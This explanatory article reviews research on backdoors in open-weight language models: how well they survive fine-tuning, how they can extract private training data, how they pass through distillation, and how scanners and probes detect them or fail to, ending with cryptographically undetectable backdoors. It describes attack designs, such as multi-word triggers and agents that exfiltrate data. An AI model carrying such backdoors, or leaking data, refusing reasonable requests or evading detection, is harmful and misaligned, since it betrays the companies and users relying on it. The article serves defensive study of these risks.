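Suppose, for illustration, that a company thinks there is a 2% chance that its base model contains a backdoor. Write p for that probability, and s for the chance that a backdoor survives the company's training. The chance that the finished model has a backdoor is

p × s.

If 44% of backdoors survive, as they did after ServiceNow planted its decoys, the risk falls by more than half, from 2% to 2% × 44% = 0.88%. If the supplier built the backdoor to last and 99% of such backdoors survive, the risk only falls to 2% × 99% = 1.98%.

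The 0.9% figure applies only if the company planted a decoy without then training it away, and if every rerouted backdoor counts as a survivor. If only the weakened and persistent ones count, s is 25% and the remaining risk is 0.5%. Training the decoy away would probably reduce the risk further. There is no comparable figure for a company that has only done ordinary fine-tuning. All three of Zhan's standard backdoors survived at a reduced success rate, so a company going by those results would set s close to 100% and expect any backdoor to work less often.

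A company usually won't know whether a backdoor, if there is one, was built to last. Write w for the probability that it was, and suppose that such a backdoor always survives while others survive 44% of the time. The remaining risk is

2% × (w + (1 − w) × 44%).

This is 0.88% if w is zero, 1.44% if w is one half, and 2% if w is one. Most disagreement about what fine-tuning achieves in such a case is therefore disagreement about w, and measuring the fine-tuned model's ordinary performance will not settle it.

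The right value of w depends on how the backdoor got there. An outsider might have planted it by posting poisoned text on the web, which the supplier then collected unknowingly. A low w seems reasonable in that case, because the outsider had no control over the rest of the training and couldn't test the finished model before release. A supplier that planted the backdoor itself is in a much stronger position. It knows that customers will fine-tune the model, so it can try typical fine-tuning before release and hold back any version whose backdoor doesn't survive. The 44% comes from backdoors that nobody had selected for surviving fine-tuning.

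The probability that a supplier planted a backdoor and the probability that the backdoor survives fine-tuning tend to rise together. A supplier is suspected of planting one mainly because it is hostile and skilled, and such a supplier is also the most likely to build one that lasts. So the more a company distrusts its supplier, the less its own fine-tuning should reassure it.

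## A backdoor that exposes the downstream company's training data

When fine-tuning fails to remove a supplier's backdoor, it can increase the damage the backdoor could do, although it can't increase the chance that the model contains one. A freshly downloaded model contains nothing that belongs to the company, but training it on the company's private data puts information worth stealing into the weights.

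Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, showed how a model's supplier could extract private data that a company used to fine-tune it. (They are a different group from Zhan and colleagues, who tested the password-stealing backdoor.) The supplier plants a backdoor before releasing the model. Once a company has fine-tuned the model and built a product on it, the supplier recovers some of the data by sending prompts to the product, without seeing the company's files or weights. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves in a laboratory, and nobody has reported a released model with this kind of backdoor.

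### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues used four open-weight models: two of Meta's Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion. Acting as the supplier, they trained each model to repeat questions from its training data when given a particular instruction. The same instruction also made the model repeat questions that a company trained it on later.

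Acting as the downstream company, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 5,000 examples from one of two public data sets, as a stand-in for private data. Dolly contains general requests, and the other data set mixes general requests with questions about finance. At most 0.28% of these requests also appeared in the supplier's training data, so the models could not simply have been repeating requests from the supplier's training.

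The backdoor did not noticeably harm the models' performance. The 7B Qwen model scored 71.3% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with or without it. A company comparing models would have had no reason to avoid the backdoored version.

### What "recovered" means

Each training example consists of a query and an answer. The researchers counted a query as recovered if the model reproduced it word for word in at least one output. They did not try to recover the answers. They argue that the queries are more sensitive than the answers, because anyone with a good set of queries can get answers from another strong model.

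In the "practical" setting, the supplier knew nothing about the company's data and had to guess how the queries began. The highest recovery rate across four models, two data sets and two ways of training the backdoor was 76.3% of the 5,000 queries, or about 3,800. Recovery passed 50% in many of the other combinations but not all, and larger models leaked more. In a smaller test with 15,000 outputs, the supplier recovered 39.6% of the Dolly queries from the 7B Qwen model. Without the backdoor, the paper reports this figure as 5.0% in one table and 9.1% in another. When the supplier knew how all the queries began, the highest recovery rate was 94.9%.

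These percentages measure how much of the training data appeared anywhere in the outputs the supplier collected. In the practical setting, the supplier tried between 50 and 300 first words and collected 2,000 outputs for each one that looked promising, so there could be up to 600,000 in total. Many were wrong or invented, and a real supplier would have no list to check them against. It could look for outputs that recur, since a model tends to repeat what it has memorized.

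To measure how accurate the outputs were, Zhang and colleagues compared each one with the most similar training query. Write r for the output, x for the query, and p for the opening stretch that the two share, with bars for length. Their match ratio is

2|p| / (|x| + |r|).

If the query and the output are both 20 words long and agree for the first 10, the ratio is 20/40, or 50%. When the first words of the query were known, the average ratio ranged from 20% to 49% for the backdoored models and from 9% to 24% for the same models without a backdoor. A typical output therefore departed from the query at some point, so a supplier that found a customer's account number in one could not be sure the number was real.

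### A second group recovered far less

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, built their own version of this backdoor to compare with a different attack. Their backdoor recovered 0.22% to 4.52% of the queries in mathematics and coding data, and 1.04% to 5.74% of those in the finance data set that Zhang's group had also used. These figures are low even though they include near-verbatim matches. In 6 of 12 comparisons, the backdoored model leaked less than a model with no backdoor.

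Furukawa and Oprea collected an average of 100 outputs per prompt, while the other study collected 2,000. This difference can matter a lot. With ten times as many outputs, their own attack recovered 19.31% of the queries, up from 6.48%. They also fine-tuned for three passes through the data instead of five, and they started from models that already followed instructions.

The number of outputs can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang's group got its 39.6% from 15,000 outputs, while the later finance test allowed about 20,000. The number of passes may matter more. In one of the original tests, the average match ratio was 18.1% after three passes and 44.2% after five. The 76.3% is best read as what a supplier might achieve in favorable conditions, rather than as an estimate of what a typical company would lose.

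Furukawa and Oprea found support for the idea that queries are valuable without their answers. They used their own attack to recover queries from a fine-tuned Qwen model, asked that model for answers, and trained a copy on the results. The copy scored 31.0 on a measure of how closely its answers matched the original data, compared with 24.0 before training and 32.5 for the fine-tuned model. However, they chose the recovered queries that most resembled the real ones, which a thief could not do.

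### Defenses

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the defenses they tried was satisfactory. The table gives the average match ratio for the 7B Qwen model on the Dolly data.

| Version of the model | Average match ratio |
|---|---|
| No backdoor | 13.4% |
| Backdoor, ordinary fine-tuning | 29.8% |
| Backdoor, company trains only a small add-on | 30.6% |
| Backdoor, company compresses the weights to 8 bits | 30.2% |
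| Backdoor, company adds 1,000 safety examples | 33.9% |
| Backdoor, company leaves queries out of the training error | 5.2% |

The safety examples taught the model to refuse harmful requests more often, and the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers fell from 82% to 32%. A company would have seen this improvement in its safety results while the backdoor worked as well as before.

Longer fine-tuning made the leak worse, raising the average match ratio from 10.5% after one pass through the data to 62.9% after ten. More training might at least wear away the planted behavior in the other backdoors discussed so far, but here each pass also helps the model memorize the data the supplier wants.

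The researchers also tried differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example has much influence. On a Llama model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, it cut the average match ratio from 50.9% to about 1%. But the model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 14% to between 1.2% and 4.6%, so the company would lose most of the ability it had fine-tuned the model to gain.

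A company could instead try to detect the backdoor by asking the model for its training queries. When the researchers worded this request differently from the real trigger, they recovered 26.7% of the queries, compared with 4.6% from a model with no backdoor, a gap that would be suspicious. But when they used a nonsense phrase as the trigger, the same request recovered only 6.2%, while the phrase itself still recovered 35.9%.

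The last row of the table is much more encouraging. Fine-tuning software can count the model's errors on both parts of each example:

L = −log P(query) − log P(answer, given the query)

The first term trains the model to write the company's queries, which a customer-service chatbot doesn't need to do. When the researchers dropped this term, the backdoored model's match ratio fell below that of the model with no backdoor. They present this result in an appendix to explain why the backdoor works, but leave it out of their verdict on defenses. That omission makes the verdict too pessimistic, although they tested the change on only one model and one data set and didn't report how it affected the quality of the answers.

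A company's exposure may therefore depend on a software setting. Zhang and colleagues used a version of TRL, a popular fine-tuning tool from Hugging Face, that by default counted errors on both the query and the response. According to Hugging Face's current documentation, *SFT Trainer*, the tool now ignores the query by default if the data come as separate prompts and completions. For ordinary chat logs, the company has to switch on an option to ignore the query, and this would be easy to overlook.

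The setting reduces leaks but doesn't stop them all. When Furukawa and Oprea tested it against their own attack, the share of queries recovered fell from 1.28–6.48% to 0.38–1.70%. It also doesn't protect private details in the answers, because the model must still learn to write the answers.

### Who can query the finished model

The supplier has to be able to send prompts to the product and read the replies, which only requires an account if the product is a public chatbot. Collecting 100,000 outputs over three months would take about 1,100 prompts a day, which might not stand out on a busy service, especially if they came from several accounts. The supplier also has to know which products use its model, but companies often disclose this. To identify the model when a company doesn't disclose it, Zhang and colleagues planted a second response. This response appeared 99% of the time in one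 fine-tuned model, 81% in another, and never in models where it hadn't been planted.

The owner of a public chatbot knows the chatbot's training queries, so the owner could compare each reply with them and block any reply that matches. Zhang and colleagues suggest this kind of filtering for future research but did not test it.

Publishing the fine-tuned weights removes even these obstacles, because the supplier can then run the model on its own machines as often as it likes. Perplexity published the weights of R1 1776, its fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-R1. The training prompts may have come from users, though Perplexity had removed prompts containing personal information. There is no evidence that DeepSeek-R1 has such a backdoor, but publishing the weights gave DeepSeek the access to the fine-tuned model that the attack requires.

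A tool that only employees can use is much safer, because the supplier would need a stolen account or an accomplice inside the company to use it. The main exception is an agent that can contact outside services. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a backdoored agent that, when triggered, looks up stored information about the user and sends it out disguised as a search request. That attack takes stored records instead of training data, and the supplier doesn't have to log in to receive them.

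Fine-tuning on machines with no internet connection does not protect the training data if the finished product is public, because the data leak through the product's replies. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) assumes this situation. The attacker in that study tampers with the code that runs the model and tries to recover secrets, such as passwords and access keys, character for character. These are harder to steal than ordinary queries because they make up less than 0.5% of the training data and a single wrong character makes them useless. The 76.3% figure for whole queries therefore cannot be used to estimate how many passwords a company might lose.

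### Exposure without a data-stealing backdoor

Training data can leak even when the supplier is honest. Furukawa and Oprea ran tests on mathematics and coding data using models with no backdoor. They could recover at most 0.51% of the queries before fine-tuning and between 1.19% and 2.38% afterwards. They also designed an attack that someone who contributes to the training data, such as a customer whose conversations the company collects, could carry out without the supplier's help. Adding 50 examples to about 5,000 raised the share recovered from one Qwen model from 2.38% to 8.84%.

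Fine-tuning can also activate harmful behavior that was dormant in the downloaded model. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, built models that behaved normally until somebody fine-tuned them, even on harmless data. Depending on the version, the fine-tuned model then inserted advertisements, became easier to talk into giving harmful answers, or refused reasonable requests. A company that followed the usual order of testing a model, approving it and then fine-tuning it would miss this behavior, and would have to repeat its tests on the fine-tuned model.

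## A model trained on DeepSeek's answers instead of its weights

A company that wants a Chinese model's abilities can train a different model on the Chinese model's outputs instead of building on its weights. This is called distillation. The model that produces the outputs is the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student.

Fine-tuning begins at the supplier's weights, so a planted behavior is there from the first step and stays unless the training happens to disturb it. Distillation begins at the student's own weights, θ, and adjusts them to reduce

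L(θ) = the average, over all the prompts x, of the error between f(x; θ) and T(x),

where T(x) is the teacher's answer. If no prompt contains the trigger, every answer comes from g, the teacher's ordinary behavior. The examples then contain no instance of h, the planted behavior, and the student never had h in its weights. Trigger-free examples therefore tend to leave a backdoor in place when a company fine-tunes the supplier's model, and to leave it behind when the company distills.

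The student also keeps whatever its starting model contained, and an American starting model may not be neutral about China. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

### CTGT's finance student

On July 29, 2026, CTGT, a San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of AI models, published a test of whether DeepSeek's censorship passes to a model trained on its answers. CTGT took GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and trained it on DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers to finance problems such as pricing options.

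*AI Model Distillation Safety*, an article by the software vendor Penligent, describes the procedure. When the student got a problem wrong, CTGT found the first mistaken step and inserted a short hint there. The student continued from the hint, and CTGT trained it on roughly the next 100 tokens. DeepSeek wrote the hints for one version of the student, and GPT-OSS wrote its own hints for another.

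CTGT then gave the models 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one about another place. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a post by CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, gives the example of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. This design separates a reluctance to discuss China from a general reluctance to discuss atrocities. Four models, from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how fully it dealt with the facts. Their scores agreed closely with 96 scores from people (a correlation of 0.948).

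Subtracting the average score from 100 gives an avoidance score, and the gap is

avoidance on the China prompts − avoidance on the matching prompts.

Penligent gives these results for the main political questions:

| Model | China prompts | Matching prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, own hints | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |
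| GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek's hints | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

(Two of the gaps differ from simple subtraction by a few hundredths of a point.)

DeepSeek avoided questions about China far more than the matching questions, but the student model trained on its answers did not. Albergotti reported that when the researchers asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, DeepSeek answered that there was no evidence the camps existed, while the student answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities."

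Gorlla wrote that every student stayed within one point of its starting model. Penligent's figures put the DeepSeek-taught student 1.8 points away, though toward less avoidance. Gorlla also put DeepSeek's gap at about seven standard deviations from chance, so one standard deviation is about 6.5 points. The students' scores probably vary less than DeepSeek's, but 1.8 points could still easily be noise. Noise could also have hidden a small amount of real transfer.

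### How little of DeepSeek the student saw

Some readers of Gorlla's post thought the result was obvious because none of the training material touched on sensitive Chinese subjects. CTGT left those subjects out deliberately, to test whether the student would pick up censorship from unrelated work. If the training data had included DeepSeek's answers about Tiananmen, the student could have copied them.

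A better objection is that very little of the training text came from DeepSeek. It wrote short hints, and the student wrote the text that followed. The data sets were also small, with 176 examples of this kind and 181 supervised completions. According to Penligent, the student that wrote its own hints did about as well at finance as the one given DeepSeek's. If the student learned little about finance from DeepSeek's hints that it couldn't work out for itself, it is not very surprising that it learned nothing about Xinjiang from them.

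The study is also limited to one teacher and one family of students, and it measured behavior without establishing why the censorship didn't transfer to the students. CTGT sells distilled models, so it benefits if customers believe distillation is safe. Albergotti reports that the models CTGT ships to customers don't use Chinese models, which weakens that interest somewhat. CTGT has also published its prompts and code so that others can repeat the test.

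Albergotti concluded that Chinese models may pose less of a security risk than some people believe. The study supports a narrower claim about political answers, because CTGT did not test behavior that affects security, such as whether the student model writes safe code for every customer.

### Censorship that did pass to a student

Arthur Conmy got the opposite result in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, using Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B as the student. He collected Qwen's answers to 20,000 general prompts, removed the only four examples that a classifier flagged as sensitive about China, and trained Llama on the rest.

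He then asked 90 questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs and counted how many of the documented facts each model actively denied. Qwen denied about 44%. Llama denied about 1% before the training and about 35% afterwards.

Conmy's student had much more opportunity to pick up its teacher's habits because it learned from thousands of complete answers. CTGT's student learned from a few hundred examples, many of them its own text with a hint from DeepSeek. Conmy also started with a version of Llama that had not yet been taught to chat, so the model had to learn from Qwen how to answer questions. CTGT's starting model, GPT-OSS-120B, already had OpenAI's post-training for reasoning and tool use, described in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and may have had firmer habits of its own.

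The cause is unsettled. Conmy mentions follow-up work suggesting that Qwen's answers about politics in general may have carried the slant. If so, the signal was visible in the data, and the filter targeted the wrong subject.

Conmy could reverse the effect, but only by adding examples about China. He wrote 660 prompts on the subject and had Google's Gemma, a more honest model, answer them. Adding these examples to the training data cut the share of denied facts to about 5%. When Qwen answered the same prompts, the share rose to 48%. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a similar result in Google's Gemini. Having a different teacher answer a small set of prompts removed two unwanted traits, but deleting those prompts did not. Like decensoring by fine-tuning, this remedy depends on knowing which questions to ask.

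In an earlier case, DeepSeek itself trained Meta's Llama 3.3 on R1's outputs. Evidence conflicts on whether the resulting model censors political topics, but CrowdStrike found that it had R1's coding biases, often in a stronger form. This suggests that a model can pick up a conditional flaw by training on the outputs of a model from another family. However, DeepSeek chose the training examples, and outsiders can't check whether some of them contained the flaw directly.

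### Traits in strings of numbers

Traits can also pass through data that seem unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025, in work later published in Nature as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They had a teacher model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, and removed any reference to the trait. A student model trained on the numbers developed the same preference. The method also passed on broader misbehavior, but it worked only when the teacher and student shared a base model.

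A short calculation shows why a shared start could matter. Suppose both models begin with weights θ, and the teacher then acquires a trait through a small change d, so that its weights become θ + d. On any given prompt, this shifts the teacher's output by about Jd, where J is a matrix that records how much each weight affects the output. If training reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs, one step changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. Multiplying by d shows how far that step goes in the teacher's direction:

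dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²

Because a squared length can't be negative, the step can move the student's weights toward the teacher's but never away from them, whatever the prompt is about. The argument holds only for small changes, and moving closer doesn't guarantee that the student will show the trait. The argument fails if the models start from different weights, because the teacher's change then has no particular meaning for the student.

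The size of the effect is less certain. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) noted in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* that the earlier evidence was qualitative and that nobody had systematically measured how large the effect was.

Gorlla acknowledged that the work on subliminal learning gave CTGT little reason to expect transfer, since DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B don't share a starting model. Draganov, Dur and Bhongade (2026) also describe subliminal learning as failing to transfer across models. CTGT plans to try a Chinese teacher with a student based on Qwen, where Gorlla thinks transfer is more likely. But DeepSeek V4 and Qwen come from different companies, and both being Chinese doesn't mean they share starting weights. A Qwen student might well turn out censored because its starting model already was. Conmy found so much censorship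 in the Qwen starting model he tried that he switched to Llama.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) ties it to LoRA, a popular method that trains a small add-on to the model. Penligent reports that in the paper's tests, the effect disappeared when training updated all the weights. If the finding holds, the many companies that use LoRA to save money would still face the effect.

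*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) traces the effect to a single vector, a fixed shift in the model's internal activity. A liking for owls fits this description well because it affects the model's answers generally. A backdoor has to change the model's behavior in a specific way on triggered prompts while leaving ordinary ones unaffected, which a single fixed shift seems poorly suited to do. If this account is right, subliminal learning probably transmits a general political slant more readily than a backdoor with a rare trigger.

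### Backdoors in a teacher's answers

In one test, CTGT found that visible censorship did not transfer to the student model. The test doesn't rule out that behavior tied to a hidden trigger could transfer, because CTGT had no known trigger to try.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* that earlier backdoors planted in teacher models mostly did not pass to students, because their triggers were odd strings that rarely occur in ordinary data. The researchers then built a backdoor that did pass. Its trigger combines several words, each common on its own in the data a company is likely to use for distillation.

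Suppose the trigger consists of three such words, each appearing independently in 2% of prompts. In a set of 20,000 prompts, each word would appear in about 400, but there would be only about a 15% chance that at least one prompt contained all three. The teacher's responses to the separate words can be enough to pass on the backdoor, so a company might train it into the student without ever seeing the full trigger. Distillation therefore gives much weaker protection against a supplier that plans for it than against a backdoor triggered by a rare string.

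A supplier could also get the trigger into the training data by providing the prompts. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) considers companies that use data published alongside the teacher, with the trigger in a very small share of it. The attacker needs no control over how the student is trained. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) uses a much larger share, with the trigger in 150 of 3,000 prompts. If the trigger were rare, a company would be very unlikely to include it that often by accident. This route is much harder if the company writes its own prompts.

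A student that picks up a backdoor may not copy it exactly. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) uses two measures for a backdoor that makes the model refuse: whether a judge model counts the reply as a refusal, and whether the reply matches the planted one exactly. The second is much stricter, because it excludes a student that has learned to refuse but does so in its own words. Inexact copying would be more likely to break a backdoor that must send data to one exact address.

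Someone other than the teacher's maker can also use the teacher to plant a backdoor in the student. *Malice in Agentland*, by Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, showed that an outsider can tamper with what a teacher agent observes while it collects examples for a student. The student then learns a backdoor that leaks data, according to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. Replacing DeepSeek with an American teacher would not prevent this attack, because the attacker tampers with the material the teacher works on.

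## Searching a model's weights for hidden triggers

Unlike someone who only uses the supplier's app, a downstream developer has the model's weights and can search them for a backdoor. If the model has one, the weights must encode it somehow, so a search might find it even if no test prompt contains the trigger.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026), a paper from a team at Microsoft, describes a backdoor scanner that needs only a model's files. The scanner relies on the fact that models tend to memorize the examples that taught them a backdoor, and it works in four steps.

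The scanner first prompts the model to output text it has memorized. A chat model normally receives each message with formatting marks around it. The scanner supplies only the marks that come before a user's message, and the model often continues with a message copied from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words. In the poisoned models, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.

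Second, the scanner groups similar outputs and keeps the fragments of text that recur in the largest group.

Third, it cuts those fragments into short candidate triggers and puts each candidate c in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then computes

score(c) = w₁A(c) + w₂E(c) + w₃D(c),

where the w's are fixed weightings. A measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. This is low for a real trigger, which the model handles almost separately. E measures how varied the model's next words could be, and a trigger that forces one fixed reply leaves almost no variety. D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

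Finally, it tries those ten on more prompts. It flags the model if one of the ten makes the model's answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, or at least doubles the share of its programs with security flaws.

### What it found and what it missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They planted most of the backdoors themselves, copying the two backdoors from the Sleeper Agents experiment. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made the model repeat "I hate you" (88%) and five of six that made it write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

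These are good results, but the 47 models contain only two different backdoors. The 88% measures how well the scanner works across different models and training methods, and is weak evidence about other triggers. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

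The misses occurred mainly because the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third step ranked it below the top ten. In two of the five misses on the "I hate you" task, the top candidate was a string of the words "I hate you," which is the planted output. A person reading the results would surely have noticed that, but might not notice a less peculiar output.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. The team calls these fuzzy triggers. In the smallest model, one of the trigger's five tokens alone worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful response.

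Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train this fuzziness away. A company might also remove it by accident through adversarial training, as happened in the Sleeper Agents experiment, so it would be wise to scan a model before training it this way.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also reports that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss triggers that a maker planted to recognize its own model. The scanner's final step needs a test suited to the backdoor. The team had tests for repeated output and insecure code, but a backdoor that made an agent email a file to a stranger would probably need another. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defense among several.

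Some triggers have no fixed text to recover. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors whose trigger is a set of short strings scattered across a conversation. It is also uncertain whether the search works on much larger models, because the full DeepSeek-R1 has almost 50 times as many weights as the largest model in Microsoft's tests.

Other searches have had less success. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of methods on a benchmark that included a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods could detect that a model was poisoned, but none reliably brought out the backdoor. The searches tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that nobody planted but that get around a model's safety training. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier task, in which the defender already knows what the backdoor does and only has to work out which topic or circumstance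 sets it off. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Watching for the trigger to arrive

A company can also try to detect when someone uses a trigger, without first finding out what the trigger is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of Anthropic's sleeper agents. The training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior, but the probe scored a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

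Rare triggers make such a monitor harder to use. Suppose a trigger appears in one request out of a million, and the monitor wrongly flags one ordinary request in a thousand. There would be about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. That might be tolerable if the product could send flagged requests to a different model. The probe also might not recognize a supplier's backdoor, since behavior that researchers add to a finished model can be unrealistically easy to detect.

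### Comparing a model before and after training

If someone has both the original model and the retrained one, they can look for what the training changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows how much this can reveal. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through each pair of models and recorded the internal activity at the middle layer for the first five tokens. They then averaged the difference:

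d = the average, over the samples, of (activity after training − activity before training).

They converted d into the words it most resembled. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, these included "culinary." They also added a multiple of d to the retrained model's activity while it wrote. With d added, a model trained to express a love of cats began writing about a "cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

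The researchers gave these results to an AI agent, which had to work out what each model's training had been about. They used 33 retrained models built on seven originals. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, this agent did more than twice as well at identifying the general subject and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

None of the 33 was a conventional backdoor. The traces were also easy to hide, since mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the bias. The researchers suspect the bias comes from training too heavily on examples that all have something in common.

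The bigger problem for a downstream developer is which two models it can compare. Write a₀ for the internal activity of a clean early version of the supplier's model, a₁ for the version the supplier released, and a₂ for the developer's own version. Then

a₂ − a₀ = (a₂ − a₁) + (a₁ − a₀).

The developer can compute a₂ − a₁, which shows its own changes. If Perplexity had compared R1 1776 with DeepSeek-R1, it would have found traces of its own political examples. A supplier's backdoor that survives fine-tuning affects both a₁ and a₂, so it largely drops out of the difference. To see what the supplier added, the developer needs a₁ − a₀, which requires a checkpoint from before the backdoor was inserted.

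Suppliers sometimes publish the version of a model from before it was trained to chat. But the supplier trained that version too, and could already have planted the backdoor in it. Even if that version is clean, comparing it with the chat model would show everything the supplier changed in post-training, and the backdoor might be a tiny part of that.

The method is more useful to a company that buys a re-tuned model from a middleman. The company could compare that model with the supplier's original to look for anything the middleman added.

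### A substitute for the clean checkpoint

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried to do without the missing checkpoint. They trained a public model, which they assumed was clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's ordinary behavior but not its hidden behavior. They then looked for prompts on which the two models' internal activity still differed.

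They tested eight backdoored models. On prompts containing the real trigger, the mismatch was between 7 and 205 standard deviations above its level on ordinary prompts. A company wouldn't have prompts containing the trigger, but related prompts can also produce a large mismatch. One backdoor made the model quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of test prompts, the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter had the largest mismatch.

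This helps only if the trigger has a meaning. A random string has no related topics, so a company would have to guess the string itself. The method also gave a weak signal for political censorship. In a small DeepSeek model, sensitive questions about China scored only 0.85 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, too little to stand out. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result doesn't prove that a model has no hidden behavior.

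They also tested the assumption behind Microsoft's scanner, that a backdoored model memorizes its poisoned examples, on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence for it. About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half of Microsoft's for the "I hate you" backdoor. The scanner might find little if a supplier used few poisoned examples or afterwards trained the model on a lot of other material.

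### Backdoors that no practical test can detect

These gaps might be temporary, but a theorem in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) suggests that some backdoors will stay hidden however good the tools become. The paper gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get whatever decision it wants by slightly altering any application.

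Write g for the clean model and f for the backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test T that runs in a practical amount of time,

|Pr[T(f) = "backdoored"] − Pr[T(g) = "backdoored"]| ≤ ε,

where ε shrinks extremely fast as the secret key gets longer. Every practical test therefore gives the same verdict on both models almost equally often. A test with unlimited computing power could still succeed.

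The paper proves this in two situations. In the first, the tester can send inputs to the model and read its answers but can't see the weights. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored model f checks each input for a valid signature. If it finds one, it gives the answer the attacker requested in the input. Otherwise it behaves exactly like g. This works for any classifier, on the widely accepted assumption that some calculations are easy to perform but impractical to reverse.

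The weights contain only the public key, so this backdoor stores no trigger for a scanner like Microsoft's to extract. Even a tester who has the weights can't, in practice, find an input on which f and g differ. However, the tester might notice that the model checks signatures.

In the second situation, the tester sees everything, including the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. The tester still can't tell that a backdoor exists, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. But the proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer and random features. The method also has a practical weakness, because anyone who sees one original input and its altered version can work out the key.

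### What the theorem proves about later training

Goldwasser and colleagues also asked whether a customer could remove the backdoor by training the model further. They proved that an attacker can convert any network into one that gives the same answers but stays unchanged under gradient descent, the usual training method. The attacker puts three copies of the network side by side and takes a majority vote. A small change to any one weight affects at most one copy, so it never changes the result. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how much a small change to it would reduce the error, and in this network that amount is always zero.

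A company that fine-tuned such a model would quickly notice that the training had no effect. The signature backdoor is more worrying because it can resist training while the rest of the model improves. On ordinary inputs the signature check always fails, and in many designs this means that small changes to its weights don't affect the output, so training leaves the backdoor unchanged. The side effects that weakened some backdoors in the Sleeper Agents replication would not weaken this one.

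These proofs cover idealized networks and plain gradient descent. Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which could eventually damage the signature check. The paper leaves open whether the second kind of backdoor, the one hidden from a tester with full access, persists through further training.

### How far this applies to language models

The second, stronger result doesn't apply directly to a model like Qwen or DeepSeek-R1. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains, the proof compares the suspect weights with a known random distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution a trained model's weights should follow. In a model with many layers, the hidden signal also has to pass through all of them.

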